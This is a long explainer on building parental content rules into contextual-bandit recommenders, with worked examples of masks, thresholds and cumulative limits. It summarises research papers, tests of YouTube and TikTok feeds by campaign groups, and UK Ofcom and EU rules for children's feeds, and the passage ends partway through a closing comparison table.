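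Applying the rule directly is the right method when the service knows both the rule and the facts it depends on. For example, "No horror for anyone under 13" requires a genre for every film and an age for every user. A service with this information already knows which films each user is allowed to watch, so using a learned score to decide could only introduce violations.

Missing labels make a content rule harder to enforce. Suppose 300 of a service's 1,000 films break the rule, and a fifth of all films have no label. Letting unlabelled films pass the mask would admit about 60 forbidden films, while blocking them would remove about 140 acceptable ones. The problem is harder when a parent can judge a film but cannot state the rule, because the service then has only examples to work from.

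### Turning a permission score into a mask

A service can still build a mask from examples by setting a threshold on the permission score and removing every film below it. Balakrishnan and colleagues compared BCTS with a mask that had the exact rule, but not with one built from the learned scores.

A threshold can produce false approvals, which let forbidden films through, and false refusals, which block acceptable ones. Suppose the same 1,000 films have learned scores that cluster around 0.8 for the 700 acceptable films and around 0.3 for the 300 forbidden ones, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each group.

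| Threshold | False approvals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 76 | 3 |
| 0.55 | 14 | 33 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 177 |

At 0.55, only 2% of the films that pass are forbidden, but the bandit can recommend forbidden films much more often than that because it doesn't pick at random. If the 14 false approvals include a horror film that this child would love, the bandit will find it and keep offering it. That one film can then cause a violation on almost every visit, unless the service avoids repeating films.

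False refusals usually do less harm in a large catalogue. If they are unrelated to the child's taste, 177 of them reduce the reward by about 0.0005, according to the earlier formula for randomly removed options. A strict threshold therefore seems worthwhile in that case, but less so when the mistakes fall on a single kind of film. For example, a model that confuses fantasy with horror could remove every film that a fantasy fan wants.

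A threshold can also enforce a rule that a weighted sum of the same scores would break. In the earlier example of a parent who allows comedies but refuses horror comedies, the learned scores were 0.67 for the comedy and 0.33 for the horror comedy. Under the weighted sum, a child who preferred the horror comedy by 0.6 would be shown it at any σ above 0.36. A threshold of 0.5 excludes it however much the child likes it.

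The right threshold depends on the amount of teaching. Scores start at zero, so the mask blocks a film that the parent has never judged. For the child with context (0.5, 0.5), a film reaches a score of 0.5 after two approvals and 0.8 after eight. A cautious service could also subtract a margin for uncertainty from each score before comparing it with the threshold, so that a film with few answers needs a higher score to pass.

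### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

In *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) build such a cautious mask while the system runs. Every option has an unknown reward and an unknown cost, both weighted sums of the option's features. A higher cost is worse, unlike a higher permission score. With high probability over the whole run, the system must keep the expected cost of its choice at or below a known limit τ in every round.

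Each round of their algorithm goes like this:

1. The learner estimates the cost of every option and adds a margin for uncertainty, which gives the highest plausible cost.
2. It removes every option whose highest plausible cost is above τ.
3. For the options that remain, it estimates the reward and adds a margin, which gives an optimistic reward.
4. It picks the option with the highest optimistic reward.
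5. It observes both the reward and the cost of that option, and updates both models.

Here is one round with invented numbers and τ = 0.3. The documentary is a film that the service already knows to be safe.

| Film | Estimated cost | Highest plausible cost | Optimistic reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.52 | Available |
| Cartoon | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.84 | Chosen |
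| Fantasy adventure | 0.24 | 0.34 | 1.18 | Removed for now |
| Horror film | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.28 | Removed |

The fantasy adventure probably meets the limit, but its estimated cost is still too uncertain for the learner to recommend it. The cartoon shares some features with the fantasy adventure, so each viewing of the cartoon also reduces this uncertainty. Once the margin of uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.05, the fantasy adventure's highest plausible cost is 0.29 and the learner can recommend it.

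The algorithm widens the reward margins, so some optimistic rewards exceed 1. An ordinary optimistic learner relies on the best option always being available, but here the best permitted film may be unavailable in the early rounds. Widening the margins pushes the learner towards films that are known to be safe but have seldom been tried, and these provide the most information about films not yet known to be safe.

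Pacchiano and colleagues also extend the method to several limits at once. A parent could set one limit for violence and another for sexual content, and a film would have to stay within both. An absolute rule and a mild preference then don't have to share a single σ.

### Why the learner needs a safe option

In the first round the learner has no data, so any unfamiliar film could exceed the limit. Without a film known to be safe, the learner would have to recommend nothing or risk breaking the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that a known safe option is available in every round. On a child's account, the parent could provide this option by naming one film.

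The service doesn't need to know that film's exact reward and cost, because it can estimate both by offering the film repeatedly at the start. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) still uses such a warm-up, playing the safe option until the learner has certified a large enough margin below the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise assumes a known safe policy. According to the review of constrained bandits in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi et al., 2025), methods that prohibit every violation need a safe policy in advance, while methods that don't require one accept some violations.

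A safe option is not enough if the films have nothing in common. The learner could then offer the documentary a thousand times and still have to show the cartoon to discover the cartoon's cost. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that no algorithm can solve the problem in that case. BCTS would have this difficulty on a service that treats each film as an arm with its own weights.

Their regret guarantee also requires that the learner be able to choose any mixture of each option and the safe one. Films can't be mixed this way, because a service can't recommend 86% of a fantasy adventure as a doctor can give 86% of a dose. Without such mixtures, the algorithm would still respect the limit if cost is a weighted sum of the features, but it might never reach the best permitted film. Lindner and colleagues' learner that queried only options known to be allowed got stuck in a similar way. A large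 catalogue with many small steps between mild and frightening films would make getting stuck less likely, though the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Stricter limits make learning slower

Pacchiano and colleagues measure regret against the best option that meets the limit in each round. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the total over $T$ rounds is at most of order

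$$\left(1 + \frac{1-r_0}{\tau-c_0}\right) d\,\sqrt{T}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, and $r_0$ and $c_0$ are the reward and cost of the safe option. The "1" is what an ordinary bandit of this type would pay, and the fraction is the extra price of respecting the limit while learning. Its denominator is the room between the safe option's cost and the limit. With little room, the learner needs very precise cost estimates before it can try anything else.

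Take the documentary, with $r_0 = 0.4$ and $c_0 = 0.05$. At τ = 0.3 the fraction is 0.6/0.25, or 2.4. At τ = 0.1 it is 0.6/0.05, or 12. The whole factor therefore rises from 3.4 to 13. Because regret grows with the square root of $T$, the stricter limit would need about 15 times as many rounds to bring the average regret down to the same level, if the bound is a fair guide. (One sentence in the paper states that smaller values of the fraction make learning harder, but the bound shows the opposite.)

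A better-liked safe film, with a reward of 0.8 and the same cost, lowers the fraction at τ = 0.1 from 12 to 4. Showing nothing can also serve as the safe option. Its reward and cost are both zero, so the fraction is 1/τ, which is 10 at τ = 0.1 (slightly better than the documentary) and 3.3 at τ = 0.3 (slightly worse).

Some of this slowdown is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, over a long enough run, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of two amounts. The first is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, as for an ordinary bandit. The second is of order $(1-r_0)/(\tau-c_0)^2$, which for the documentary is 25 times as large at τ = 0.1 as at τ = 0.3. Whether the square is necessary is still an open question.

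Learning was also slower under tighter limits in their simulations, which used ten features and limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The limit of 0.8 made no practical difference, because an option with the highest possible reward had a cost below 0.561. Their algorithm had lower regret than an earlier method based on Thompson sampling.

### What a limit on expected cost still allows

Suppose a film badly frightens one in five children who watch it. If a bad fright counts as a harm of 1 and any other outcome as 0, the expected harm is 0.2. Every recommendation of the film therefore meets a limit of 0.3, even though the film badly frightens a fifth of the children who watch it.

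Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, put the limit on the cost that actually occurs. They require it to stay at or below τ with probability at least $1-\delta$ in each round. Their actions are levels, such as doses, and a higher level increases both the average cost and its spread. The learner has to leave room for bad luck:

$$g\left(\text{expected cost} + \kappa\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right) \le \tau$$

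Here $g$ is the strength of the dose on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected cost is for a full dose, and κ measures the noise. With an expected cost of 0.2, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the bracket is about 0.5. The largest permitted strength at τ = 0.3 is therefore 0.6, whereas a limit on expected cost would allow a full dose.

In experiments, the new method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. A baseline that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, and did worst at the tightest limit. The new method needs no separate safe option, because a dose of zero is always safe. A film service has no dose to reduce, so it would have to switch to a milder film.

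Pacchiano and colleagues also study a looser rule, which would suit a child's account badly. Their learner may choose at random, and only the average cost over that random choice has to meet the limit. With the estimated costs in the table above, a service could offer the fantasy adventure on 90% of visits and the horror film on the other 10%, and the average cost would be 0.296, just within the limit. The advantage of this version is that it works even when the options share no features. In the first round, the learner could offer an unknown film with a probability of 26% and the documentary otherwise, and the average would stay within the limit even if the unknown film had the maximum cost of 1.

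All these methods observe a cost after every choice, which is impossible in the IBM setting because the parent leaves after the teaching phase. The service could still keep using the cautious mask from the end of teaching. The films on the list would remain safe with high probability, but the list would never grow. If teaching ended before the fantasy adventure became available, the service would never offer it to this child, and regret would rise on every visit.

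A service might replace the parent's verdict with other signals, such as a complaint or the child switching off a film in fright. These would identify some films that upset the child, but not the forbidden films that the child enjoys, which are the case the parent's rule exists for.

### Penalties and constraints in a driving simulation

Lindner and colleagues tested whether human preferences work better as a limit or as a penalty subtracted from the reward. They used a simulated car on a three-lane road. The program chose a way of driving for 20 time steps, and its reward in the basic scenario depended on holding a target speed.

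Other preferences covered how the car should behave. Each had a weight, including 0.8 for getting too close to other cars, 0.5 for driving backwards, and 0.3 each for speeding and leaving the road. In the constrained version, the program maximised reward while keeping the weighted total at or below 1. In the penalised version, it maximised

$$\text{reward} - \lambda \times \text{weighted total}$$

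and the researchers tried many values of λ. They then changed the task in two ways. In one scenario the car had to pull over to the right, and in the other three vehicles blocked the road ahead.

The constrained version worked in all three scenarios without adjustment, while the penalised version needed a different penalty weight λ in each. The penalty that suited the basic scenario was too strong when the car had to pull over, so it did not complete the task. On the blocked road, the penalised version traded the penalty off against the reward for speed and tried to drive between the vehicles, while the constrained version stopped. Even with the smallest λ that kept the car within the limit, the penalised version earned less reward than the constrained one in every scenario.

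The weights in this comparison came from the simulator. The comparison therefore supports limits as a way of expressing preferences, but it does not show how mistakes in what a system has learned from people would affect either version. In a separate test, ACOL learned the constraint from simulated yes-or-no answers. It needed about 100,000 answers with its guarantee intact and about 1,000 with hand-tuned intervals.

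The result applies closely to BCTS, because its weighted sum is a penalty in another form. Dividing the BCTS score by σ gives

$$\text{reward} + \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma} \times \text{permission}$$

so σ = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and σ = 0.25 to λ = 3. A new child or a new set of films changes the rewards, much as a new goal did for the car, so the slider may need a new setting just as λ did.

The penalty also reduces the reward. In the earlier example of a horror film, a thriller and a family film, no value of σ selects the thriller. To keep the horror film out, the parent has to lower σ until the family film is selected, with a reward of 0.3. A mask with a threshold of 0.4 removes the horror film (permission score 0.1) but keeps the thriller (0.5), which is then selected, with a reward of 0.55. The weighted sum still penalises the thriller for being less wholesome than the family film,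 even though the parent accepts both.

### Putting permission strictly first

Another family, called lexicographic bandits, ranks objectives by priority and uses each lower objective only to break ties on those above it. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (Xue, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an option with expected rewards of (5, 5, 2) beats one with (5, 4, 8). The options tie on the first objective and the former has the higher reward on the second, so the third doesn't matter.

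If permission is the first objective and is either yes or no, all permitted films tie on it and reward decides among them, so the ideal choice is the same as with a perfect mask. With graded scores, however, strict priority is far too rigid. As with BCTS at σ = 0, the child's taste would not affect the choice between two films whose scores differ even slightly. *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (2017) formally makes the same point that its second objective matters only if at least two options tie exactly on the first in some context. A service would have to create the ties itself, by using a threshold to turn the scores into yes or no.

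Ties are also hard to recognise from noisy data. Two films with estimated permission scores of 0.80 and 0.79 may be equally acceptable, or one may be slightly better. More answers narrow the possible difference but never prove it is zero. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) shows that a learner without prior knowledge of the expected rewards can never be sure which option is best under strict priority.

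Xue and colleagues get round this by giving the learner extra information. Their first algorithm takes as input the number of options that tie for best at each level. It tests the options on the first objective and eliminates the clearly worse ones until that number is left, then moves on to the second objective. Their second algorithm uses all the objectives from the start, so a poor result on a lower objective can help eliminate an option early. It requires λ, which here means the most an option can gain on a lower objective for each unit it loses on a higher one. With yes-or-no permission and rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 1 is always enough.

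For the second algorithm, they prove that regret on the first objective grows no faster than about $\sqrt{KT}$, where $K$ is the number of options, the same rate as with a single objective. With two objectives, the bound for the second is larger by a factor of $1+\lambda$, so at most double when $\lambda = 1$. In a simulation with ten options, three objectives and 10,000 rounds, both algorithms kept regret low on all three objectives, while a standard single-objective bandit kept it low only on the first.

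If the first objective is yes-or-no permission, each forbidden choice adds 1 to the regret on that objective, so the regret equals the number of violations. These theorems provide the bound on violations that BCTS lacks, but they do not ensure that every recommendation is permitted, because the learner finds out that a film is forbidden by offering it. With three films, two objectives and 95% confidence, the formula for the first algorithm allows up to about 690 offers of the horror film. The real number would probably be far lower, but even a few are too many if a child is watching. Like the methods with cost limits, these algorithms also need to be told after every choice whether it was permitted, so they are better suited to the teaching phase.

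*Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extends strict priority to options that pair two sets of features, such as those of a user and a film. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) lets the order of priority change with the situation, though its method plans a sequence of actions and is not a bandit. A service on a family's television could put permission first for a child and reward first for an adult, provided it can tell who is watching.

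## Limits on the total or average

A cumulative limit applies to the total or average over many recommendations, so the system may break the rule in some rounds as long as the total stays within a budget. With an advertiser's budget, for example, the platform can run an expensive advertisement in the morning if it spends less in the afternoon. A parent might similarly allow no more than one film in ten to be frightening.

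### A weight that rises with the violations

Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, describe a bandit that gives the rule more weight as violations accumulate. Every option has an unknown expected reward and an unknown expected cost, both between −1 and 1, and a cost of zero or less meets the rule. For a yes-or-no content rule, a forbidden film can have a cost of 1 and a permitted film a cost of 0. The running total of costs, $Q$, is then the violation count. A round goes like this:

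1. A child arrives with context $c$.
2. For every film, the system predicts the reward, $\hat f$, and the cost, $\hat g$. The predictions can come from a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network.
3. It combines them into one score, $\hat f - w(Q)\,\hat g$, where the weight $w$ depends on the running total.
4. It picks a film at random, with higher probabilities for films with higher scores.
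5. It observes the film's reward and cost, updates both models and adds the cost to $Q$.

The random choice in step 4 provides the exploration. The system picks each film with probability $1/(a + 2\gamma \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is the difference between the film's score and the best score, $\gamma$ controls how strongly the system favours the best film, and $a$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two films whose scores are 0.6 apart and $\gamma = 10$, the system picks the lower-scoring film about 8% of the time.

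One weight Sarkar and Sinha use is $w = 2Q/V$, where $Q$ is the violation count and $V$ is a constant. With $V = 16$, the weight is an eighth of the violation count. If we ignore exploration, the scores for the earlier horror film, with a reward of 0.9, and the family film, with a reward of 0.3, change as follows.

| Violations so far | Weight | Horror film's score | Family film's score | Choice |
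|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Horror film |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.30 | Horror film |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Horror film |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.30 | Family film |

After five violations the system switches to the family film and stays with it, because the violation count never falls. BCTS with a fixed σ of 0.75 puts a constant weight of a third on permission, so it would offer the horror film on all 1,000 visits. The child's taste also affects the outcome less with the adaptive weight. A child who preferred the horror film by only 0.1 would get it once instead of five times, but both children end up with the family film.

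However, somebody has to report the cost after each recommendation. If the parent leaves after the teaching phase, as in the IBM system, $Q$ stops changing and the weight is fixed again.

### How many violations the guarantee allows

Sarkar and Sinha prove bounds on both regret and total violation. The bounds depend on $U_T$, the total squared error of the predictions over $T$ rounds, which for a linear model with $d$ features is of order $d \log T$. If regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy that never picks a forbidden option, both quantities are at most of order

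$$\sqrt{K\,T\,U_T}$$

where $K$ is the number of options and the violation bound carries an extra logarithmic factor. With $T$ = 50,000 and $d$ = 10, $U_T$ is about 108 and $\sqrt{T\,U_T}$ is about 2,300, or just under 5% of rounds. Three films raise this to about 4,000, and 100 options to about 23,000.

The constants in the proof make the guarantee much weaker. If $U_T$ is exactly $d \ln T$ and there are three films, the proof limits violations to about 390,000, which is more than the total in a run of 50,000 recommendations. The bound drops below the number of rounds only after about nine million rounds. The proof's weight grows exponentially with $Q$, but so slowly that it would reach only 0.00015 if all 50,000 recommendations broke the rule. A service could use a steeper weight, like the one in the table, but the proof would no longer cover it.

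The theorem is therefore mainly about the long run. The share of rounds with a violation shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, which could matter to a platform that pools millions of recommendations, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a family whose child opens the app 1,000 times.

Costs in this framework may also be negative, so that good choices offset bad ones. Suppose the family film has a cost of −0.25 because the parent considers it wholesome. With the same weight as before, the system offers the horror film four times in a row, then settles into a cycle of one horror film for every four family films. The total cost never exceeds 5. This counts as a success under a cumulative limit, although a fifth of the child's recommendations are for a film the parent forbade.

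The bound of order $\sqrt{K\,T\,U_T}$ does not cover that kind of trade, because its proof for costs that can be negative first replaces every negative cost with zero. When Sarkar and Sinha allow offsetting, and compare the system with a policy whose expected cost is zero or less in every round, the bound on regret and violation loosens to order $\sqrt{K}\,T^{3/4}\,U_T^{1/4}$. In the example, ignoring constants and the number of films, this looser bound is about 10,800, compared with 2,300 for the first.

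Sarkar and Sinha also consider a fixed budget for the whole run, such as ten frightening films a year. Some earlier methods stop when the budget runs out, which requires an option that uses none of it, such as recommending no film. Sarkar and Sinha's system keeps recommending films and may exceed the budget. If the service has a reliable label for frightening films, it needs neither method, because it can count them and mask the rest after the tenth.

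### What a total can hide

Ben Yahmed and colleagues point out that a limit on the total does not penalise a system for alternating between breaking the rule and more than meeting it. To discourage this while their system learns, they add up only the shortfalls, so that a surplus in one round can't cancel a shortfall in another.

Their own example is a film platform that guarantees each content provider a minimum revenue. A total is the right measure because the provider cares how much revenue it receives, not which viewers it comes from. The platform can recommend a weaker provider's films only where they are nearly as good as the alternatives. A parent who wants a fifth of recommendations to be documentaries could use the same approach, and the system would offer them on the evenings when the child minds least.

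In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) compared a limit on the total with a limit on each recommendation. They worked at Facebook, which wanted to upload users' videos at higher quality without making uploads less reliable. In 1,000 simulated problems with 100 options each, a method that applied the limit cumulatively ended up breaking it in more than 40% of individual rounds when the limit was loose, because it offset options that failed the limit with options that more than met it. A version that checked every choice always kept to the limit, but it hardly departed from the existing policy and so earned much less reward.

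Daulton and colleagues' own algorithm came between the two. It draws one plausible model of reward and reliability, removes the options that break the limit under that draw, and picks the most rewarding of the rest. It had low regret and broke the limit only occasionally, when a draw was unlucky.

They checked each choice for the sake of fairness, because an average can hold steady while uploads become less reliable for one group, such as people with high-quality videos. The same could happen on a children's service. If 1,000 children each get 20 recommendations a day, a limit of 1% allows 200 forbidden ones, which could be every recommendation that ten of the children receive that day.

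A cumulative limit is therefore the wrong rule for material that no child should see even once, such as sexual violence. A parent who forbids it wants every film containing it excluded, however many harmless films the child also watches.

### Setting a threshold from users' reports

Conformal risk control limits an average by using past feedback to set a filter in advance, rather than learning as it goes. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) uses it to limit the share of unwanted items in a list of recommendations. An item counts as unwanted if the user flags it after seeing it.

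The method works with any existing recommender that gives each item a score. The service keeps only items that score at or above a threshold, θ, and fills the list from those. The score can be the predicted probability that the user will not flag the item, which is close to a permission score. To choose θ, the service takes $n$ users whose feedback it held back from training and calculates $\hat R(\theta)$, the average share of unwanted items their lists would have contained. It then uses the lowest threshold for which

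$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\theta) + \frac{1}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha$$

where α is the largest acceptable share. The left-hand side is the average after adding one imaginary user whose whole list is unwanted, which guards against the next user being worse than those in the data.

Suppose α is 5% and the service has tried three thresholds.

| Threshold | Unwanted share in the held-back data | Left-hand side with 99 users | Left-hand side with 999 users |
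|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 0.6 | 3.8% | 4.8% | 3.9% |

With 99 users the service has to use 0.6. With 999 it can use 0.5, which leaves more to recommend.

The left-hand side is always at least $1/(n+1)$. If a service applied the method to one child, with a parent's verdicts on single films as the held-back data, 99 verdicts could support a limit of 1% at best, and a limit of one in 1,000 would take 999. No number of verdicts would be enough for a limit of zero. De Toni and colleagues find that a target of zero forces the service to remove or replace every item.

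The guarantee holds on average over users, and it assumes that future users resemble those in the held-back data. It also requires that a stricter threshold never raises the unwanted share of the list, which simple filtering does not ensure. De Toni and colleagues give an example of four videos in which the only unwanted one scores 5 and the others score 1. A threshold of 2 removes the other three, so the unwanted share rises from 25% to 100%. Only a threshold above 5 removes the unwanted video, and then the list is empty. The service can restore the guarantee by judging each threshold by the highest unwanted share at any stricter one, but that can make the filter very strict.

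To avoid short or empty lists, De Toni and colleagues refill them with videos that the user has already watched without reporting. Some users report a video on the second viewing, so the method accepts only videos that the user watched for more than a set fraction of their length the first time.

### What viewers report on Kuaishou

De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform. The data cover about 27,000 users over one month in 2022 and record when someone pressed "Report" or "Do not recommend". The researchers analysed only the 7,601 users (about 29%) who did so at least once. Even in this group, 96% of users flagged fewer than one video in 100, and 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000, so a recommender that relies on these flags has very little data to learn from.

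People watched about the same proportion of the videos they reported as of those they did not, so a system that maximises watch time would treat both much the same. This supports keeping the rule separate from the reward. Very short viewing is a doubtful early sign of unwanted content, although De Toni and colleagues suggest it could be one. In their comparison, viewers skipped ordinary videos just as readily, and 21% of all recommendations got no watch time.

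Reporting a video also did not reliably stop it from reappearing. About 8% of the users in the group were shown a video again after they reported it.

In the main experiment, the researchers built lists of 20 videos from data on 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, and repeated the test ten times. The measured share of unwanted videos met the target at every setting, both when the system only removed videos and when it also replaced them. Removal alone cut more than necessary and sharply reduced ranking quality. Replacement preserved more of that quality, although both approaches lost some new videos that users would have liked. When the researchers dropped the condition on earlier watch time, the method missed its targets because users went on to report some of the replacements.

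Two models that learned from reports as well as views needed more replacements than two that did not, probably because there were so few reports. Users who filed many reports had the most influence on the single threshold, so those who filed few had more videos removed than their own feedback justified.

Even a low percentage limit can allow many unwanted videos on a service like this. The users in the group watched an average of 7,417 videos each in the month, so a limit of 1% would allow the average user about 74 unwanted videos, or more than two a day.

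The larger difficulty with a child's account is that a child who enjoys a forbidden horror clip will not flag it, so the calibration counts it as wanted. If the child watched it to the end, the method also treats it as a safe replacement and may show it again. A parent would have to supply the flags for both the calibration and the list of replacements.

### Sliders for the mix of viewpoints

*Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates a news search engine with a different kind of user-set constraint. The constraint limits how far the mix of liberal and conservative articles can shift towards what the user clicks on, but does not forbid any article.

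The demonstration showed two feeds side by side. Both began with popular articles, took each article's political leaning from ratings by the company AllSides, and treated a click as a reward of 1. In the ordinary feed, a user who clicked only on liberal articles could end up seeing nothing else. In the balanced feed, two sliders set the lowest and highest permitted share of liberal articles, with defaults of 20% and 80%. The bandit could personalise the feed between those bounds, but further clicks had no effect once the share reached one of them.

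These sliders are easier to understand than σ because a bound of 80% means the same for every user, however strong their preferences and whatever the scale of the rewards. For a child's feed, a parent could cap fighting videos at 10% or ask for at least 20% nature programmes. The cap limits the share of fighting videos, not the number, so a child who watches 200 videos in an evening could still see 20 fighting videos, while one who watches ten could see only one.

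Kapoor and colleagues do not settle how the bounds should be set, since asking users directly may not always be practical or desirable. Someone who wants a one-sided feed can widen the bounds.

### When the harm comes from repetition

Rossi told VentureBeat in 2018 that the IBM system "focused on single recommendations" and that the team planned to add constraints on sequences of actions. Dickson's article connected this plan with filter bubbles and technology addiction, where something harmless once can do damage when repeated. A parent who approves one dieting video in the BCTS teaching phase has in effect approved an unlimited number of them, because the permission score does not depend on what the child has already seen.

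YouTube has a limit of this kind for teenagers. In 2023 it announced, in *Continued support for teen wellbeing and mental health on YouTube*, that it would limit repeated recommendations of three kinds of video to teenagers in the United States: videos that compare physical features and idealise some types over others, videos that idealise particular fitness levels or body weights, and videos that show social aggression such as intimidation. The company's advisers thought one such video might be harmless but repeated viewing was a problem for some teenagers, because teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they keep seeing messages about ideal standards. YouTube later extended the limit to Europe. Neither announcement gives the number of such videos that YouTube will recommend before the limit applies.

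The closest thing to a measurement is a test by a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024) describes the test, which used the simulated account of a 13-year-old girl interested in dieting. Of 1,000 recommendations, one in three was for harmful eating disorder content, and almost two in three were for eating disorder or weight loss content. The group's 2025 edition for the EU compares its test with YouTube's stated limit on repeated recommendations.

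The group repeated the test in 2026. According to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026), the harmful share had fallen to one in nine. A BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline describes the procedure for the British account. The researchers watched ten videos about dieting and body image, then classified the next 100 that YouTube suggested. One in ten was harmful, down from one in four in 2024.

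The fall is large, but it is weak evidence of the repetition limit's effect. YouTube was also acting against eating disorder videos that broke its rules and ranking them lower in recommendations (Tubefilter, 2026). Those measures target single videos, and the headline figure counts harmful videos, which a teenager should not see even once. The milder weight loss videos are a better test of a repetition limit, but the comparison between the two years excludes them. Britain's online safety duties also took effect between the two tests, while the EU was already enforcing its digital services law. The test had no comparison group of accounts without the limit.

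A later test by the same group, now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, suggests how exposure can build up on a service that follows a user's interests. *Protect Kids from Online Harm*, a campaign page, describes the group's TikTok accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. Within eight minutes, one account received harmful content about improving its owner's looks. By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's policies. After the researchers simulated growing anxiety about body image, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm. The page is meant to get readers to lobby Congress and gives few details of the method, so these figures are best treated as an illustration. The figures also combine posts that would be harmful if seen once with posts that become harmful through repetition.

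A bandit could handle repetition with fairly small changes if the service labels the relevant videos. The service would add the number of dieting videos the child has seen in the past week to the context, and ask the parent about that number during teaching. Suppose the learned permission score for another dieting video is 0.95 minus 0.1 for each one already seen that week, and the mask blocks any video scoring below 0.5. The child could see five in a week, and the sixth would be blocked however much the child wanted it. The rule still limits a total, but the system can check it before every recommendation and doesn't need a verdict afterwards.

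The period a limit covers matters as much as the percentage. A limit of 5% over 1,000 videos would allow 50 dieting videos in a single evening if the other 950 were about something else.

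## Where the rule, the content label and the viewer's age come from

A mask needs three facts to remove a film: what the rule forbids, what the film contains and how old the viewer is. The methods described so far take all three as given. On a real service, the rule may come from a parent, a regulator or the company. The content label often comes from the film's supplier, and the age may be whatever the user typed when signing up.

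### What Ofcom asks of a child's feed

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services on which users share content to protect children from harmful material. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that describe how. The first children's codes came into force on 25 July 2025, according to *UK Online Safety Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. A company that adopts a code's measures counts as complying with the duties they cover. It may use other measures instead, but must then keep a record of how they meet those duties.

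The Act sorts harmful content by severity. "Primary priority" content is pornography and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. "Priority" content includes violent, hateful and abusive material, bullying and dangerous stunts. A company may also identify other kinds of harmful content in its risk assessment. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* sets different rules for recommenders depending on the kind of content.

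If a service has a medium or high risk of carrying primary priority content, Ofcom wants its recommender to exclude from children's feeds anything that the available information indicates might be such content. This is a mask with a strict threshold, since suspicion is enough to exclude a video, though Ofcom does not quantify how strong the suspicion must be. If a moderator reviews the video and clears it, the recommender may show it again. A video that no user has reported and no system has flagged still gets through.

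For priority content other than bullying, and for other kinds of content the service has identified, it can either exclude a video or give it "a low degree of prominence". The service should take account of the risks to children of different ages when designing the system.

Low prominence is a weaker demand, and a service could easily implement it badly. Suppose a service subtracts 0.4 from the score of every fighting video. For a teenager who loves these videos, one with a predicted reward of 0.9 still scores 0.5. If nothing else in the feed scores above 0.45, the fighting video stays at the top. The BCTS weighted sum has the same weakness. A service could avoid it by restricting the position directly, for example by never placing such a video among the first 50.

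Ofcom also wants large services with a medium or high risk of at least two kinds of harmful content to let children give negative feedback on a recommendation. The service should then exclude that video from the child's feed and show fewer like it. Services don't always exclude videos that users object to. Kuaishou, for example, sometimes showed users a video again after they had reported it. The measure doesn't address harmful videos that a child enjoys.

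These measures cover every UK user unless the service has used "highly effective" age assurance to determine that the user is an adult. A user of unknown age therefore gets the child's feed. A company that doesn't want to check ages can comply by applying the filter to everyone.

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to the Protection of Children Code of Practice* would add measures for responding to crises. They leave the recommender measures unchanged.

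### What the European Commission asks

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms accessible to minors to ensure that minors have a high level of privacy, safety and security. The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) explain how the Commission will judge whether a platform has done so. The Commission commits itself to applying the guidelines, but a platform that follows all of them does not automatically comply with the law. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Small companies are exempt unless the Commission has designated their platform as very large.

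The Commission wants platforms to prevent minors' exposure to recommendations that could put them at risk, "particularly when encountered repeatedly". Its examples include dieting content, unrealistic beauty standards, distressing violence and content that glorifies or trivialises mental health problems. Platforms should also apply this to content that someone has flagged but nobody has yet checked, which is similar to Ofcom's standard of suspicion. The word "repeatedly" suggests a cap on how often such content may appear, but the Commission doesn't specify how many videos or over what period.

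Unlike Ofcom's code, the guidelines also cover the signals a bandit uses as its reward. The Commission distinguishes implicit signals, such as watch time and clicks, from explicit ones, such as a stated interest in a topic or a request to see less of something. It says platforms should give priority to explicit signals and use implicit ones only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests. The invented film service in the earlier examples scores a film by whether the child finishes it, which is an implicit signal, so the service would need such an assessment before learning from it. A star rating would count as explicit.

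| What the regulator asks for | Closest form of constraint |
|---|---|
| Ofcom: exclude suspected primary priority content | Mask with a strict threshold |
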